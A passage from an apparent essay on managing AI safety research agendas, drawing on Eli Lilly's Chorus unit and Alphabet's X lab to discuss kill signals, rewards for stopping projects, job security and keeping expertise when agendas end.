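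Chorus may have saved Lilly no time on the unit's first successful drug, a painkiller. *Lilly's Chorus Experiment* (Longman, about 2007) reports that the drug reached proof of concept in 29 months for $3.2 million, while Lilly's average was 40 months. But Lilly's ordinary teams prepared for manufacturing and large trials during those months, and a drug from Chorus needed another 6 to 12 months for that work, which brings the total to 35–41 months. Chorus saved money mainly on the drugs that failed, because nobody had paid for this preparation.

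The success rates aren't a fair comparison either, because Chorus and Lilly's other teams worked on different drugs. Chorus took on many drugs with unproven biology, which should have lowered its rate. But it also avoided drugs that had difficult manufacturing problems or whose benefits no early measurement could predict, and avoiding them should have raised its rate.

Drug approvals are a less disputable measure. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted four for Lilly from 2006 to 2014, with about $10 billion of research spending per approval, the second-highest amount among 13 large companies. This doesn't show that Chorus failed, because it received only about a tenth of Lilly's early-stage budget and drugs take around 14 years to develop. But Chorus's apparent gains had not yet shown up in Lilly's results.

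Chorus also had to persuade the rest of Lilly to act on its findings. When Longman wrote, Lilly's main research organization had accepted only two of Chorus's drugs for full development. Some staff may have feared that they would lose their jobs if Chorus succeeded. Roche had tried a similar scheme in the late 1990s and abandoned it.

A large safety funder could set up a unit like Lilly's Chorus to run decisive tests on other groups' agendas, and AI agents would make the tests cheaper. The unit would suit agendas with a good proxy task, such as finding flaws planted in a model. Lilly's head of research thought Chorus would be no use for heart failure drugs, because many look promising on early measures and then fail to keep patients alive. Early measures can be misleading in the same way for many safety agendas.

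### X and the bonus for stopping

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a laboratory called X that looks for radical new technologies and expects most of its projects to fail. Its head, Astro Teller, said in a talk at Stanford (*Celebrating Failure Fuels Moonshots*, 2016) that when a team with several full-time members ends its project, he brings them on stage and tells everyone that they did more for innovation that quarter than anyone else in the room. He said they get applause, bonuses and a holiday, and can then start a new project or choose one to join. Teller admitted that colleagues feel cheated the first time they see this, but said that by the tenth time it seems normal.

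X also uses stopping conditions, which it calls kill signals. *The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual* (Teller, 2016) gives the example of Foghorn, a project that made carbon-neutral fuel from seawater. The chemistry worked, but the team could not see how to compete with the price of gasoline within five to ten years. They were tempted to wait for a breakthrough, but they had agreed on the kill signals at the start and shelved the project. X keeps project teams small and lends them engineers, designers and policy experts from a permanent pool, so fewer people lose their work when a project ends.

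These are the company's own accounts, and nobody seems to have compared how soon X's teams stop with how soon they would without the bonuses. X does drop many ideas. Teller told DLD in *Radical Innovation* that X had evaluated about 2,000 ideas in 15 years, and Malik (2025) reports in *CEO of Alphabet's X, Astro Teller, on What Makes a Moonshot* that Teller put its "hit rate" at 2%. But most of the ideas X looks at last only hours or weeks, and it is much harder to end a project after people have spent years on it.

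Eugénie Rives, who led one such project, gives a less cheerful account in *Moonshot Compost* (2022). Rives shut down Move, a robotics project for the logistics industry, a few weeks before its first customers were due to use it. Rives knew that the project wasn't on course for the radical breakthrough X wanted, but optimism and loyalty to the team got in the way of clear judgment. Rives made the decision with X's leaders, and winding the project down was the most painful experience of Rives's career. X had been celebrating endings for years by then, so its rewards evidently didn't prevent escalation of commitment, though they may have shortened it. Many of Move's staff found work on other Alphabet projects, as X had promised.

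A promise of another job depends on the budget to fund it. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's Moonshot X lab cuts staff, turns to outside investors* reported that X laid off dozens of people, mainly support staff, in January 2024, and that the laboratory had produced "few durable businesses thus far". X also began to turn more of its projects into independent companies with outside investors. Bloomberg's *Google's Ambitious Moonshot Lab Comes Back to Earth* (2024) describes one of them. Kathryn Zealand was developing a powered exoskeleton to help people like her grandmother walk, and X's leaders suggested making it for warehouse workers or switching to video game controllers. Zealand left and started a company to pursue the original idea, on a lower salary.

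A safety organization could similarly let staff take an agenda with them when they leave. If it gives them the code, the data and a few months' pay, they can continue the work after the organization stops it, which makes a mistaken decision to stop less harmful.

### What to reward

Bonuses for stopping can encourage people to quit too early, especially on agendas that are slow to produce results. Suppose a team earns an extra month's pay each time it ends a project. A team that starts and ends a project every six months would get two extra months' pay a year, while a team that gives each project a fair two-year trial would average half a month's.

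X's standards may also be too high for safety research. In the Stanford talk, Teller recalled asking about 30 people on a struggling project who would give it 18 hours a day for the next 18 years if necessary. Nobody raised a hand, and about three hours later they agreed that the project was good but not great and should end. X can drop good projects because it is looking for enormous successes. But many people would refuse to promise that much even for a sound agenda, and a merely good safety agenda may be well worth finishing.

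It is safer to reward a decisive test, whatever the result. Researchers then have no reason to design a test that their agenda is bound to pass or bound to fail. Chorus came close to this by judging experiments on how much they changed its estimates. Someone outside the team should decide whether a test was decisive, or its members will claim that every result changed their minds.

Promotions can follow the same principle. Researchers deserve credit for a negative result if the test could have come out positive, they ruled out the obvious alternative explanations, and other people can use what they found. By this standard, DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders should count for at least as much as another small reduction in reconstruction error. But promotion committees often count papers, and negative results are harder to publish.

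There is little good evidence that such changes work in companies. A Harvard Business Review article describes a chemicals company that introduced staged decisions, strict reviews and deadlines, but its failure rate didn't improve because skillful advocates always found numbers to support their projects. The company then began hiring different kinds of people for early and late development. A semiconductor manufacturer changed its rewards to encourage quick failure based on evidence. Both companies reportedly became more productive, but the article doesn't name them or give any figures.

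Secure jobs are probably more useful than bonuses, since even severance pay encouraged exploration in the lemonade stand experiment. Large organizations can offer security fairly cheaply, because they usually have vacancies. When a small group closes, a funder could arrange for its staff to spend six months at another group the funder supports. Both sides would learn whether they wanted to work together, and the second group would gain someone who knew why the first agenda had failed.

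### Thin teams and lost expertise

A portfolio can spread people too thinly. For a six-person team, the agenda in the worked calculation was worth pursuing for about two years without a breakthrough. If the team split evenly between two such agendas, and three people worked exactly half as fast as six, each agenda would need almost four years. The full team would take just as long to try one after the other, so splitting would only delay the answer on the first.

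But small teams are often slower than that. If three people work only a third as fast as six, each agenda is worth continuing for about 2.7 years, and the group will drop 64% of sound agendas instead of 37%. A three-person group should therefore run one agenda rather than five, have one member spend a day a week on alternatives, and rely on its funder for diversity.

People who keep changing agendas may also never learn any subject deeply. Teller imagines a team that finishes a long project, loses all its code and tools, and has to start again. Teller guesses that rebuilding everything would take about 10% of the original time, because most of the work was learning what to do. If that is roughly right, most of the value of a half-finished agenda is in its researchers' heads, and a group that splits them up loses it. MIRI ran this risk when some of its researchers left after 2020 and again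 when its last theory team left in 2024.

This is a reason to keep a team together when its agenda ends, but it can become an excuse never to end one, since every agenda has experts who would be hard to replace. A cheaper precaution is to pay one member of a three-person team to spend half of the following year maintaining the code, writing down what the team learned and answering questions from anyone who wants to revive the agenda. That costs a sixth as much as continuing the agenda.
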